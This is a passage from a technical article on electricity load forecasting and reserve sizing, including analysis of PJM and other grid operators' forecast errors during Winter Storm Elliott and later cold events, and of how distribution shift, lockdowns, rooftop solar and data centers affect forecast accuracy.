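Suppose an operator forecasts a peak of 100,000 MW, and its errors follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2,000 MW. To have enough capacity on 99.9% of days, it needs to cover an error 3.09 standard deviations above the average:

3.09 × 2,000 = 6,180 MW

Plants also fail. The operator first allows for the average amount of capacity it expects to lose, then adds reserve for worse days. If outages vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1,500 MW and are independent of the forecast errors, the squares add:

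3.09 × √(2,000² + 1,500²) = 3.09 × 2,500 = 7,725 MW

The total is less than the sum of the two separate reserves because a very large under-forecast would rarely coincide with very large outages. Severe cold makes the coincidence more likely, since it can raise demand for heating and stop plants from running at the same time. With a correlation of 0.6, the reserve becomes:

3.09 × √(2,000² + 1,500² + 2 × 0.6 × 2,000 × 1,500) ≈ 9,700 MW

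The correlation therefore adds almost 2,000 MW, even though the forecast and the plants are no less reliable on average. The table gives the reserve needed at three levels of coverage.

| Risks covered | 90% of days | 99% of days | 99.9% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast error only | 2,560 MW | 4,650 MW | 6,180 MW |
| Forecast error and independent outages | 3,200 MW | 5,820 MW | 7,725 MW |
| Forecast error and outages, correlation 0.6 | 4,020 MW | 7,300 MW | 9,700 MW |

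PJM has used a simpler method. Its proposed manual language sets day-ahead scheduling reserve, as a percentage of load, by adding the 80th percentile of under-forecasts over three years to a three-year average of unplanned outages (PJM, 2014). The under-forecast component was 2.11% for 2014 and 2.165% for 2021 (PJM, 2020). On a 100,000 MW peak, the 2021 figure would be 2,165 MW.

PJM left over-forecasts out of the calculation because they don't cause a shortage of capacity. The component equals the 80th percentile of the under-forecasts, so one under-forecast in five was larger than the component. If forecasts are too low on half of all days, the component would be large enough on about 90% of days.

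Using an average for generation outages is riskier in winter. A storm in January 2024 raised outages to three times the seasonal average, according to *Generation Outages During Extreme Cold Weather* by MRO, the reliability body for much of the central United States and Canada. A reserve sized for average outages would fall short on such a day even if the load forecast were perfect.

PJM's long-term adequacy studies treat this link more carefully. *Resource Adequacy Risk Modeling and Capacity Accreditation in PJM* (Graf, 2025) reports that forced outages are correlated across plants. The adequacy model calculates an hourly load profile for each weather pattern going back to 1993. It also shifts the weather by up to six days in either direction, so that a historic cold snap can fall on a workday, a weekend or a holiday. Day-to-day reserve calculations could use the same approach, drawing load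 errors and plant outages from the same past days instead of estimating them separately.

### Why real errors have fatter tails

Large forecast errors are more common than a normal distribution predicts. If errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2%, the daily peak would be under-forecast by 9% about once in 800 years, yet errors reached 9% in the December 2022 storm. In January 2026, PJM's peak errors averaged 1.87% in size, but it over-forecast the January 27 peak by 7.65%. If errors with that average size were normally distributed around zero, one as large as 7.65% would occur about once in 900 days.

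The spread of load forecast errors varies from day to day, since a one-degree error in the temperature forecast changes the load forecast far more on a hot day than on a mild one. A misplaced cold front can also push the errors for many cities in the same direction, so fewer of them cancel out. The model may also be less accurate in conditions that rarely appeared in its training data.

Suppose the standard deviation of the forecast error is 1,500 MW on 95% of days and 6,100 MW on the other 5%. The standard deviation over the year is still 2,000 MW, so the basic calculation would again give a reserve of 6,180 MW. But load would exceed the forecast by more than this reserve on 0.8% of days, about eight times as often as intended. Covering 99.9% of days would take a reserve of about 12,500 MW.

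Forecast errors are hardest to measure on the difficult days because there are so few of them. Three years of daily peaks give about 1,100 errors, of which only one can be expected to fall beyond the 99.9th percentile. An operator that sets its reserve directly from those records is therefore relying on one or two days, and if the three years include no severe storm, it will underestimate the reserve it needs.

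### Balancing the cost of too much against too little

Covering every possible forecast error would be extremely expensive, so an operator has to weigh the cost of a shortage against that of spare capacity. If each megawatt short costs nine times as much as each megawatt spare, the cheapest plan covers the 90th percentile of load, the level that load exceeds only 10% of the time.

To see why, consider adding one more megawatt to the plan. If there is a 20% chance of needing it, the expected saving is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and the expected waste is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so it is worth adding. At a 10% chance, both come to 0.9 and there is nothing more to gain. In general:

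best coverage = cost of a megawatt short / (cost of a megawatt short + cost of a megawatt spare)

For the normally distributed errors above, the 90th percentile is about 102,560 MW. Suppose each spare megawatt costs one unit and each missing megawatt costs nine. Planning for exactly 100,000 MW would then cost about 7,980 units a day on average, compared with 3,510 for the 90th percentile. The forecast is equally accurate in both cases, and the costs differ because the operator plans for a different amount of capacity.

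The ratio of shortage cost to surplus cost varies. The first few hundred megawatts of a shortfall may require only running an expensive turbine or importing power, while the last few hundred may require cutting off customers. Covering 99.9% of days would minimize cost if a megawatt short cost 999 times as much as a megawatt spare. That ratio is plausible for a blackout but far too high for an hour when a neighboring grid can sell power.

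### The time left to respond

An under-forecast does less harm if the operator discovers it while there is still time to start slower plants. Suppose the 18:00 peak will be 5,000 MW above the forecast. The operator has 3,000 MW of idle plants that need five hours to start, 2,500 MW of turbines that can start within an hour, and a separate 3,500 MW of reserve. Its largest running plant produces 1,400 MW.

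The consequences of a 5,000 MW day-ahead forecast error depend on when the operator discovers it. At noon, the operator can still start all the slower plants and 2,000 MW of turbines, leaving the reserve untouched. At 17:00, the turbines cover only half, and the other half has to come from reserve. That leaves 1,000 MW of reserve, which is less than the output of the largest plant, so the operator could no longer cover that plant's failure.

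| Time before the peak | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|
| Two to five days | Warn plant owners, postpone maintenance, secure fuel and start the slowest plants |
| One day | Commit most other plants |
| Six hours | Start plants that need up to six hours, arrange imports and call on flexible customers |
| One hour | Start turbines, hydroelectric plants and batteries |
| Minutes | Use reserve and, if that runs out, cut off customers |

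Operators should therefore size reserve using the error of the latest forecast that still leaves time to start other plants. If the standard deviation falls from 2,000 MW a day ahead to 1,200 MW six hours ahead, and enough plants can start in six hours, the reserve for forecast error falls from 6,180 MW to about 3,710 MW. In a draft manual revision, PJM (2024) similarly measures under-forecasts from the forecast made eight hours before the expected peak.

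Earlier warnings can be useful even when they are less precise. PJM issued a Cold Weather Advisory for January 24 to 30, 2026. Such an advisory gives plant owners two to five days' notice that a Cold Weather Alert may follow, according to the American Public Power Association. Under an alert, PJM can postpone planned maintenance or recall equipment that is out of service. Later that week, ISO New England's *Tight operating conditions expected on New England power grid this weekend* (2026) warned on a Wednesday of narrow energy margins from Friday to Sunday. The warning came from a 21-day forecast that also accounts for fuel stocks and outages. ISO New England still expected to meet demand and its reserve requirement.

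NERC wrote BAL-007-1 partly to encourage this kind of preparation. In a draft rationale, NERC (2024) pointed out that existing rules on operating plans did not extend beyond the next day, which limited operators' options.

### Forecasting high on purpose

Since under-forecasts are more dangerous than over-forecasts, an operator could add 2% or 3% to every forecast. This requires no new software and takes effect immediately. It can also protect against risks that the model misses, such as a storm unlike any in its training data. An experienced dispatcher who raises the forecast before a storm may well prevent a shortage.

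But consumers pay for the extra plants. When market revenue does not cover the cost of a plant that the operator ordered to run, buyers of power generally fund an additional payment to the owner. If an operator kept 3,000 MW of unneeded plants on for 16 hours a day at $10 per megawatt-hour, it would cost $480,000 a day, or about $175 million a year. Those plants would also push down market prices, weakening the incentive for batteries and flexible customers to help.

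Forecasting too much load can also add to fuel costs. Slides from PJM (2025) explain that plant owners left with unburned gas because load did not appear would probably have to resell it at a loss. Large volumes left on a pipeline also make it riskier to operate. The slides show that PJM forecast a peak of 145,104 MW for January 22, 2025, which was 11,302 MW more than the 133,802 MW that buyers bid for in the day-ahead market. The market also cleared 3,000 MW of reserve available within 30 minutes, about a quarter of that gap. Adding 3% to the forecast would have widened the gap by about 4,350 MW.

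Buyers may not bid for all the power their customers will use, so the gap doesn't mean PJM's forecast was too high. This is also why an operator needs its own unbiased forecast. If the operator routinely inflates it, plant owners and traders cannot tell how much of the gap is expected load and how much is precaution.

An unbiased forecast with a separate reserve is usually better than a padded forecast. With a forecast of 100,000 MW and a reserve of 2,560 MW, the operator has as much capacity as it would with a padded forecast of 102,560 MW. It can also specify how quickly the reserve must respond, pay for it openly and increase it when a storm is coming. Some operators already set reserves based on predicted uncertainty.

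Separating the two also prevents double counting. If forecasters add 2,560 MW and the reserve team, unaware of this, adds another 2,560 MW, the operator will have enough capacity on about 99.5% of days. But at the nine-to-one cost ratio, the average cost would be almost 50% higher than with the 90% plan.

Deliberately over-forecasting load may still make sense in an emergency if the reserve rules can't be changed in time. The operator should then record the original forecast and the dispatcher's adjustment separately. Otherwise, nobody can later tell whether the model was accurate or the adjustment made up for a bad forecast.

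### What lower error is worth

The best-known estimates of the value of better forecasts are decades old. In 1985, Derek Bunn and E. D. Farmer put the cost of each additional percentage point of forecast error in Britain at about £10 million a year. In *Analysis of the Value for Unit Commitment of Improved Load Forecasts* (1999), Benjamin Hobbs and colleagues simulated forecast errors, used those forecasts to choose which plants to start, then calculated the cost of meeting the actual load. When MAPE was between 3% and 5%, reducing it by one percentage point lowered variable generation costs by about 0.1% to 0.3%.

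A grid with an average load of 100,000 MW and variable costs of $30 per megawatt-hour spends about $26 billion a year on generation, so those percentage savings would be worth roughly $26 million to $79 million a year. An operator that already has a MAPE below 2% could save less from a further improvement, because running plants can cover small errors at little cost. Since 1999, batteries, wind and solar power have also changed how grids respond to errors.

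Better forecasts can also reduce the reserve a grid needs, but by a smaller percentage than they reduce forecast error. In the example with independent outages, cutting the standard deviation of forecast errors by a quarter, from 2,000 to 1,500 MW, lowers the reserve needed to cover 99.9% of days from 7,725 to about 6,560 MW. The reserve falls by only 15% because it must also cover plant failures, which are as frequent as before.

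The saving in reserve can disappear if the forecast improves only on ordinary days. In the fat-tailed example, suppose a new model cuts the standard deviation on the easier 95% of days from 1,500 to 1,000 MW but doesn't improve on the other 5%. The average error on a 100,000 MW peak falls from about 1.4% to 1.0%, which would look excellent in a paper and could save fuel on most days. But the operator would still need about 12,500 MW of reserve to cover 99.9% of days.

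## How demand forecasts performed in severe winter storms

Winter Storm Elliott crossed the central and eastern United States between December 21 and 26, 2022. On December 14, the National Weather Service predicted a high risk of temperatures far below normal from December 22 to 25, according to FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023). Grid operators therefore knew more than a week ahead that load would be high, but most of those in the storm's path underestimated how high, and several had to cut off customers (load shedding) to keep the grid stable.

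At the worst point, plants with a combined capacity of 90,500 MW had failed unexpectedly. Operators in the Southeast shed more than 5,400 MW of load, the most ever in the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that serves most of the eastern half of the country. Forecast errors and plant failures both contributed to the emergency, so an analysis must separate their effects before using the storm as evidence about forecasting.

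### PJM's forecasts for December 23 and 24

During Winter Storm Elliott, PJM forecast a peak load of 126,968 MW for Friday, December 23, 2022, but load reached 136,010 MW, so the forecast was 6.6% too low. Saturday's forecast was 7.2% too low, at 121,723 MW against a load of 131,113 MW. These figures come from PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023). The actual loads include an estimate of what customers would have used if PJM had not paid some of them to cut back. S&P Global gives a higher peak for Friday, about 140,500 MW, but published it three months before PJM's report.

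PJM kept updating its forecasts as the storm approached. *Winter Storm Elliot PJM Performance* (Sotkiewicz, 2023), a critical presentation to an industry workshop, traced the updates for two individual hours, one near each day's peak.

| Time of forecast | For 18:00 on December 23 | For 08:00 on December 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Day before, 05:45 | 123,499 MW (−9.3%) | 119,745 MW (−8.6%) |
| Day before, 09:45 | 124,439 MW (−8.6%) | 119,798 MW (−8.6%) |
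| Day before, 11:45 | 125,821 MW (−7.6%) | 119,837 MW (−8.6%) |
| Day before, 17:45 | 125,821 MW (−7.6%) | 120,177 MW (−8.3%) |
| Day before, 23:45 | 125,821 MW (−7.6%) | 126,155 MW (−3.7%) |
| Same day, 05:45 | 125,475 MW (−7.9%) | 129,244 MW (−1.4%) |
| Same day, 11:45 | 125,475 MW (−7.9%) | |
| Same day, 17:45 | 130,409 MW (−4.3%) | |

The forecast for Friday evening hardly changed for a full day, and the one change PJM made overnight was in the wrong direction. Fifteen minutes before the hour, it was still 4.3% too low. Sotkiewicz calculates that error after adding 1,500 MW to the metered load, to allow for the cutbacks PJM had just asked customers to make. Against the metered load alone, the forecast was 3.2% too low.

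After Friday's evening peak came in far above forecast, PJM raised its forecast for Saturday morning by almost 6,000 MW between 17:45 and 23:45. By 05:45 on Saturday, the error was down to 1.4%, or close to zero when compared with metered load. That left operators a little over two hours, enough time to start turbines but not most other plants.

During Elliott, manual adjustments by PJM's staff improved the peak forecast for Friday but probably worsened the one for Saturday. On Thursday, they raised Friday's forecast from 124,600 to about 127,000 MW. On Friday, while they were preparing Saturday's forecast, load was running below the forecast. They concluded that holiday routines were holding demand down and would do so again on Saturday, so they lowered their preliminary Saturday forecast of 124,000 MW by about 2,300 MW.

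The low load on Friday morning was a poor guide because the coldest air was still moving into the region. But the staff had some reason for their conclusion, since PJM had tended to over-forecast load during past winter holidays and had changed its procedures to correct for this. In a severe cold snap, that correction made the under-forecast worse.

PJM also under-forecast overnight demand. Demand normally falls after midnight, but on Saturday its lowest point was higher than the peak on any December 24 in the previous ten years. PJM usually pumps water uphill during those hours at its pumped-storage plants, which generate power when the water flows back down. This time it had no power to spare, so the plants had very little water left for the morning peak.

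### Missing cold days in the training data

PJM told S&P Global that its model "had never seen the conditions" of December 23. PJM had trained its forecasting models on data from mid-2019 to mid-2022. In some areas, the temperature fell 29°F in 12 hours, compared with a previous PJM record of 22°F in 2014. The cold also arrived on a holiday weekend, and Christmas Eve had last fallen on a Saturday in 2016, before the training data began.

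PJM says Friday's peak load was almost the same as the one it expected for a normal winter, and it was not among the region's ten highest winter peaks. Sotkiewicz lists those ten peaks. The most recent was in January 2019, a few months before the training data began, so the data included none of them.

Sotkiewicz argues that PJM should have looked at its own history, particularly January 30, 2014, when load reached 136,437 MW in similar cold. His advice was to "forget about the calendar" and look at the weather. This is a fair criticism of the choice of training data, although that day was an ordinary Thursday, and in 2014 appliances were older and there were far fewer rooftop solar panels. A longer record includes more cold days, but the oldest of them are less like the present.

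The limit on how high some networks can forecast is unlikely to explain PJM's error. The region's load usually peaks in summer, at levels higher than on December 23, so the models' training data included larger loads, but few winter loads that high. PJM's explanation covers the combined forecast from all its models, so it does not show whether the neural networks did better or worse than the rest.

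Other operators had similar errors in their day-ahead peak forecasts:

| Operator | Date | Forecast | Actual load | Under-forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | December 23 | 126,968 MW | 136,010 MW | 6.6% |
| PJM | December 24 | 121,723 MW | 131,113 MW | 7.2% |
| MISO | December 23 | 100,033 MW | 105,916 MW | 5.6% |
| ERCOT | December 22 | 67,775 MW | 73,658 MW | 8.0% |

MISO searched its historical December data and found no days with temperatures close to those expected for December 23, a spokesperson told S&P Global. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in the central Plains, had a forecast error of 9%. It lacked past data on extreme wind chill, and said its models may also have lowered the forecast to account for snow and ice that never came.

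ERCOT's under-forecast shrank to about 4% on December 23, when its load set a winter record. The grid operator's head of system operations said the cold was deeper and arrived faster than national weather models had predicted. ERCOT was also relying on other forecasts after problems with a software upgrade.

ISO New England forecast its peak almost exactly. A spokesperson could not give a specific reason but said that New England uses less electricity for heating and may have had temperatures closer to normal, which would have given its software more comparable days. Its forecasts were less accurate outside peak hours, when the Arctic air moved farther east than expected.

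### What the federal inquiry found

The federal inquiry examined the eight grid operators at the center of the emergency, including PJM, TVA and Duke Energy's two utilities in the Carolinas. TVA, the Tennessee Valley Authority, supplies power in Tennessee and parts of six neighboring states. FERC and NERC's *December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott Grid Operations* (2023) gives the operators' combined under-forecasts of peak load:

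| Peak | Two days ahead | One day ahead |
|---|---|---|
| December 23 | 23,047 MW (8.8%) | 17,773 MW (6.8%) |
| December 24 | 13,316 MW (5.1%) | 10,033 MW (3.9%) |

The worst day-ahead forecast for December 23 was 11.6% too low. For December 24, the largest day-ahead error is 5.0% in the presentation but 7.2% in PJM's own report. The inquiry may have used a later version of PJM's forecast, since the one from 23:45 the night before was much closer.

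The final report gives a higher average error of 9.88% across the 64 forecasts that the eight operators made one to four days before the two peaks. Only eight of the 64 were too high. The average is higher partly because it includes the earlier forecasts. It is also a simple average, so a small South Carolina utility counts as much as PJM.

Some operators later ran backcasts, which repeat the load forecast using the actual weather, and the results were still wrong. Errors in the weather forecasts were therefore only part of the problem, and the models had also misjudged how customers would respond to the cold. Most of the operators used three years of past loads, and for one of them the cold was three standard deviations below normal December lows.

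Electric heating may explain much of the extra load. Heat pumps draw heat from the outside air, which becomes harder as the air gets colder, so many have a backup heater that turns electricity directly into heat. FERC and NERC report that a home's hourly demand can be four times as high at −10°F as at 32°F. A model trained on milder winters would have few examples of this steep rise.

The speed of the temperature drop added to the effect. On a normal winter day, heating systems switch on and off at different times, so only some are running at any moment. When the temperature drops 40 degrees in a few hours, most run continuously, and the differences in timing between households that usually make a region's load smooth and predictable largely disappear.

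PJM found no large recent shift toward electric heating in its region, which makes it less likely that its training data had become outdated. Backup heaters in homes that already had heat pumps could still have contributed to the forecast error, because they would have run much less in the milder winters the models trained on.

Two utilities that added a margin to their forecasts, Santee Cooper in South Carolina and LG&E/KU in Kentucky, had the lowest errors for December 24. Almost everyone forecast too low in this storm, so these two results are weak evidence for using a margin in general.

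### Would the forecast error alone have caused an emergency?

On the morning of December 23, PJM expected to have about 158,000 MW of capacity available. It had already scheduled about 142,000 MW and could start another 16,000 MW of combustion turbines during the day. The margin seemed very comfortable because the forecast peak was 127,000 MW.

Then plants began to fail. PJM recorded 13,449 MW of outages in the hour before 05:00 and 33,040 MW in the hour before 18:00, an increase of about 19,600 MW. If the 158,000 MW left out the plants that were already down in the early morning, the effects of the failures and the higher load can be separated roughly as follows:

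| Evening of December 23 | Usable capacity | Load | Capacity left |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 158,000 MW | 127,000 MW | 31,000 MW |
| With the higher load only | 158,000 MW | 136,000 MW | 22,000 MW |
| With the plant failures only | 138,400 MW | 127,000 MW | 11,400 MW |
| With both | 138,400 MW | 136,000 MW | 2,400 MW |

PJM was also exporting about 1,500 MW in that hour, which leaves 900 MW in the last row. It was required to hold 1,667 MW of synchronized reserve, the fastest kind, but fell below that level for part of the hour. The estimate is therefore close to what happened, even though it ignores transmission limits and plant start-up times.

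On these figures, PJM had trouble because the forecast error and the plant failures happened at once. The forecast error alone would almost certainly not have caused an emergency. With 22,000 MW left, PJM could have covered the higher load, its exports and its reserve. The plant failures alone would have left a smaller margin, but probably still enough.

The forecast error made the failures harder to handle. By 16:17, load was rising faster than PJM could raise generation, so it called on its synchronized reserve and kept using it for almost two hours. A large plant failed at about 16:58, while that reserve was in use. PJM needed 15 minutes and 52 seconds to return its area control error to its level before the failure, 52 seconds longer than NERC's standard normally allows. At 17:30, with area control error near −3,000 MW, PJM declared a level 2 energy emergency.

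PJM's expectations about supply were even less accurate than its load forecast. Recent experience suggested that 5% to 10% of generation might fail in bitter cold, but by Saturday morning 24% had failed. For 92% of the outages, plant owners gave PJM less than an hour's notice or reported the failure afterward. On Friday evening, PJM also expected customers in its paid programs to cut their use by 4,336 MW, but they cut it by about 1,100 MW.

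By Saturday morning, about 47,000 MW of PJM's generation was unavailable, including plants that had not started on time and pumped-storage plants that had not refilled. PJM needed imports, mainly from New York, but did not shed load. If conditions had worsened, it could have lowered the voltage across its grid, which FERC and NERC say would have saved about 1,700 MW. After that, it would have had to shed load.

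TVA and Duke both shed load. TVA had lost nearly 6,000 MW of generation by 08:00 on Friday, equal to almost 20% of its peak load. It shed load on Friday and Saturday, for nearly eight hours in total and by as much as 3,000 MW. Duke's two utilities shed load for about three hours on Saturday, by more than 1,900 MW at their worst points, cutting power to roughly 500,000 customers. Neighboring utilities were also short of power and had little to sell to TVA and Duke.

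Forecast accuracy did not determine which operators cut off customers. Santee Cooper had one of the lowest forecast errors for Saturday, but it lost more than 800 MW of generation and shed 86 MW of load for 17 minutes. PJM had a much larger error and shed no load.

### How a low forecast can keep plants offline

A low forecast can reduce the number of plants able to run, so forecast error and plant failures are not always independent, although the separation above treats them that way. PJM expected a large surplus for Friday, so it did not call on its slowest-starting plants. By that evening, about 3,000 MW of these plants could no longer start in time. Another 1,692 MW was out for maintenance that PJM could have interrupted, but only with 72 hours' notice.

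Gas plants had a further problem because they had to buy fuel before a long weekend. Sotkiewicz shows that on the morning of December 23, traders bought and sold gas for delivery from December 24 to 27. At that point, PJM's forecast for the next morning was still 8.6% too low. The inquiry found that many gas plants had not arranged fuel in advance, and that no fuel was available by the time operators told them to run. A higher forecast might have led PJM to notify some of these plants sooner.

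Sotkiewicz suggests that most or all of the fuel shortages were failures of coordination between the gas and electricity industries. Even if he is right, gas supply problems accounted for only about 11,000 MW of the roughly 47,000 MW of generating capacity unavailable in PJM on Saturday morning. Gas production in Appalachia had also fallen sharply because wells froze, so ordering gas earlier could not have secured fuel for every plant.

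A better load forecast would not have stopped equipment from freezing, but starting plants earlier might have prevented some failures. Among PJM plants that had not run in the four weeks before the storm, 70.5% had an outage during it. Running them beforehand might not have helped, because plants that rarely run may also be older or less well maintained. FERC and NERC still suggest warming up plants before the coldest weather arrives.

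### What the inquiry recommended and PJM changed

After Winter Storm Uri hit Texas in 2021, a federal inquiry called for forecasting staff who understood the effects of backup heating. In September 2023, FERC and NERC recommended that operators start improving their short-term load forecasts for extreme cold, and sharing methods that work, by the end of that year.

The final report on Elliott also recommends that operators assess several risks together, days before a storm: a wider range of loads, fuel shortages, frozen plants and neighbors that have no power to sell. Operators' short-range plans usually start from a single load forecast and allow for the loss of one or two plants. The report also suggests paying plants to get ready before extreme cold, even if the operator turns out not to need them.

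PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Recommendations* (2024) reports that by December 2023 PJM had strengthened its forecasting staff and set up a process for adjusting forecasts when extreme weather makes a large error more likely. It had also begun running its planning department's load model alongside the operational models. The planning model uses a different method and a longer history, which addresses the lack of cold days in the training data.

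PJM was still working through the recommendations of an independent review of its forecasting and extending its weather forecasts from 7 to 15 days. Its summary does not give the planning model's error for December 23 and 24, 2022. Checking that error would be the obvious first test of whether a longer history helps.

### Winter Storm Uri in 2021

Uri was far more destructive than Elliott, mainly because so many power plants failed for so long. Operators in Texas and the south-central United States shed more than 20,000 MW of load, almost all of it in ERCOT. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for up to four days, and estimates of deaths range from over 200 to over 800. FERC and NERC say ERCOT came within four minutes of a possible complete blackout.

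Richard Glick, a former chair of FERC, told S&P Global that demand in both Uri and Elliott was "far greater than had been forecast". The forecast error in Uri is hard to measure because an operator cannot meter the power that disconnected customers would have used. If an operator forecasts 70,000 MW, sheds 20,000 MW and meters 50,000 MW, the forecast may look 40% too high when it was right or too low. Any error figure for such a storm depends on an estimate of the unmet demand.

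### The January 2025 cold

Several Arctic storms crossed the country in January 2025. PJM, TVA and other operators had record winter demand, but none shed load. FERC and NERC's *January 2025 Arctic Events* (2025) reports that unplanned outages peaked at 71,022 MW, compared with 90,500 MW during Elliott. The improvement was larger than the difference between those totals, because the 2025 figure covers most of the Eastern and Texas grids, while the Elliott figure covers only part of the Eastern grid.

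PJM's forecast seems to have been close on at least one very cold day. PJM predicted a peak of 145,104 MW for January 22, and its new winter record that month was about 145,000 MW. The comparison is approximate because the record is for a single instant, while a forecast peak is normally an hourly average.

Load was also easier to forecast in the 2025 storms than in Elliott because temperatures fell less sharply. In ReliabilityFirst's region, which includes much of PJM, the average 12-hour temperature drop was about 37°F in Elliott and 18°F in the worst of the 2025 storms. In the Southeast, the drops were 35°F and 18°F. The coldest days of January 2025 also came well after the winter holidays, so forecasters did not have to estimate how Christmas would affect demand.

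FERC and NERC credit the better outcome to earlier plant commitments, better preparation and closer coordination with the gas industry. These changes would have helped even if load forecasts were no more accurate, so the absence of load shedding is not evidence that the forecasting models had improved.

### Winter Storm Fern in 2026

PJM, MISO and ERCOT forecast too much load during Winter Storm Fern in late January 2026. On January 27, when the weather was much warmer than expected, PJM over-forecast load by 7.65%, a slightly larger percentage error than either of its day-ahead errors in Winter Storm Elliott.

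PJM's new process for adjusting forecasts in extreme weather could have raised them, although PJM's explanation of the January 27 error mentions only the temperature. Adding a margin, as Santee Cooper and LG&E/KU did during Winter Storm Elliott, would have increased the error. With an extra 3%, PJM's forecast for that day would have been almost 11% too high.

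## Why models fail when conditions change, and methods meant to help

PJM's under-forecasts during Winter Storm Elliott are an example of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the conditions in which an operator uses it. Weather or load can fall outside the range of the training data, as in record cold. Customers can use a different amount of power than before at the same hour and in the same weather, as they did during the 2020 lockdowns. The forecast can also change the load when large users respond to it or the operator acts on it.

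Researchers call such changes over time concept drift. The survey *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) separates real drift, in which the same inputs lead to a different outcome, from virtual drift, in which only the inputs change. It also distinguishes abrupt, gradual and recurring changes. How much retraining helps depends on the type of change and on how much data the new conditions have produced.

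| What changes | Example | What retraining can do |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs leave the training range | Record cold | Nothing during the first such event, but it may help with the next one |
| The same inputs lead to a different load | Lockdowns, rooftop solar | Remove much of the error within weeks, if recent data get enough weight |
| The forecast or the operator changes the load | Large users cut consumption at a predicted peak | Little, unless the model forecasts the response separately |

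### Inputs outside the training range

If PJM had retrained its models on the night of December 23, 2022, during Winter Storm Elliott, it would have added only one very cold day to a three-year training record of about 1,100 days. The storm's second peak was hours away. Retraining helps with the next storm if the cold days are still in the data, but a rolling three-year window would have dropped Elliott in December 2025, a month before Winter Storm Fern.

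Load can also fall outside the training range when temperatures stay within it. ERCOT expected a peak of about 92,200 MW in summer 2026, above the 2023 record of about 85,500 MW, according to Axios' *Texas grid braces for record summer demand* (2026). Record load followed in July and August (FactSet, 2026). On a scale from 0 to 1 fitted to Abubakkar and colleagues' ERCOT data, a load of 92,200 MW would be 1.12.

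An operator can check for this in advance by comparing the next day's forecast weather with the training data. Before Elliott, a check on 12-hour temperature changes could have flagged the record drop as soon as it appeared in the weather forecast. The warning would have given operators a reason to hold more reserve, though it would not have corrected the load forecast.

### Errors during the 2020 lockdowns

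Lockdowns changed how much power customers used and when they used it. Chen, Yang and Zhang (2020), in *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, compared Boston weekdays with similar weather. Load had a clear double peak on March 20, 2019, but was fairly flat on the same date in 2020, with a small peak in the early evening. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) estimates that lockdowns lowered load by 5.6 GW in France and 3.3 GW in Germany.

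| Forecast | Before the lockdown | During the lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| California operator, day-ahead | 1.28% too high (April 2019) | 5.39% too high (April 2020) |
| Germany, day-ahead | 3.51% too low (April 2019) | 2.49% too high (April 2020) |
| France, model with no adaptation | MAPE of 1.39% | MAPE of 4.83% in the first month, then 3.12% |

The figures for California and Germany come from Chen and colleagues, who used grid operators' published forecasts. By April 2020, people there had been at home for about a month and forecasters had already made manual corrections. Germany's error shrank, but its forecasts went from too low to too high, a swing of six percentage points.

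The French figures come from *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020), by Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, who work for EDF, France's main electricity provider. They tested the type of model EDF relies on most, a generalized additive model (GAM). A GAM adds up smooth curves, one for each input or group of inputs, such as temperature or time of year. This one also used the load from a day and a week earlier, so its inputs reflected the drop in load almost immediately, but its forecasts stayed too high.

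The reason seems to be that the model had learned how load normally changes from one day to the next. Monday's load is usually well above Sunday's, and Saturday's is below Friday's. During the lockdown, every day resembled a Saturday. When the researchers fine-tuned the GAM on lockdown data, only the weights on past load changed noticeably. The Monday weight fell most clearly, and the Saturday weight rose.

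Most of these errors were over-forecasts, which cost money but rarely leave a grid short of power. Reopening could cause the opposite error, because a model that has adapted to low demand will under-forecast when businesses start up again. Returning to the old model may not work either. *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19* (Prabowo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that the load of a building complex in central Melbourne did not fully return to its earlier pattern after restrictions ended.

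### Rooftop solar and data centers

Rooftop solar changes load slowly enough to give a model plenty of new data, but frequent retraining is not enough if the training data go back too far. Suppose new panels lower noon load by 400 MW every year. A model trained on the last three years, with no input that reflects the panels, learns roughly the average of those years, which is about 600 MW above today's load. Nightly retraining leaves this error in place because the data are still 18 months old on average. A one-year window reduces the error to about 200 MW but discards most of the examples of rare weather. PJM avoids this tradeoff by using a forecast of solar output as an input.

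Electric heating is harder to track because a region could add heat pumps over several mild winters before a model had any data on how much power they use at 0°F.

Data centers and cryptocurrency mines add load to the grid in large blocks. *Forecasting for Large Loads* (2025), from ESIG, an association of grid specialists, points out that many of these customers have no historical data, and their contracts are a poor substitute for it. *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025) reports that ERCOT had approved a group of data centers for 2,805 MW, but the most they had drawn was 1,397 MW. A forecast based on the approved figure would have been about 1,400 MW too high even at that peak.

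Large computing loads can also drop without warning. A NERC alert describes several unexpected drops of more than 1,000 MW, most of them in 2024 or 2025, as well as rapid fluctuations and repeated ramping up and down. A day-ahead model cannot predict the minute when equipment will disconnect, so operators have to cover these drops with reserves and automatic controls. The drops hardly affect average accuracy, because a 1,000 MW error that lasts one hour adds only 1.4 MW to a month's mean absolute error.

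This evidence shows why data centers are hard to forecast, but not how much they have raised day-ahead errors. An operator could measure this by metering them separately and calculating the error with and without them.

### Forecasts that change the load

Some large electricity users in Texas watch for demand peaks so they can avoid using power during them. ERCOT's four coincident peak (4CP) program charges them for transmission based on their use during four 15-minute intervals, the ones with the highest grid demand in each month from June to September. Grid Status' *ERCOT's 4CP Summer Demand Roller Coaster Takes Off as Storage Flips Outcomes* gives a rate of $66.67 per kilowatt. At that rate, a 100 MW mine that runs through one of the four intervals would pay about $1.67 million for it.

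Users have to decide whether to cut consumption before they know which interval will count as the official peak, because ERCOT determines it only after the month ends. In June 2026, Luxor Energy told its mining customers to cut consumption on two consecutive days, the second with a peak of about 80,000 MW, according to TheEnergyMag's *Texas' Peak Game Is Getting Harder as AI Load Floods ERCOT* (2026).

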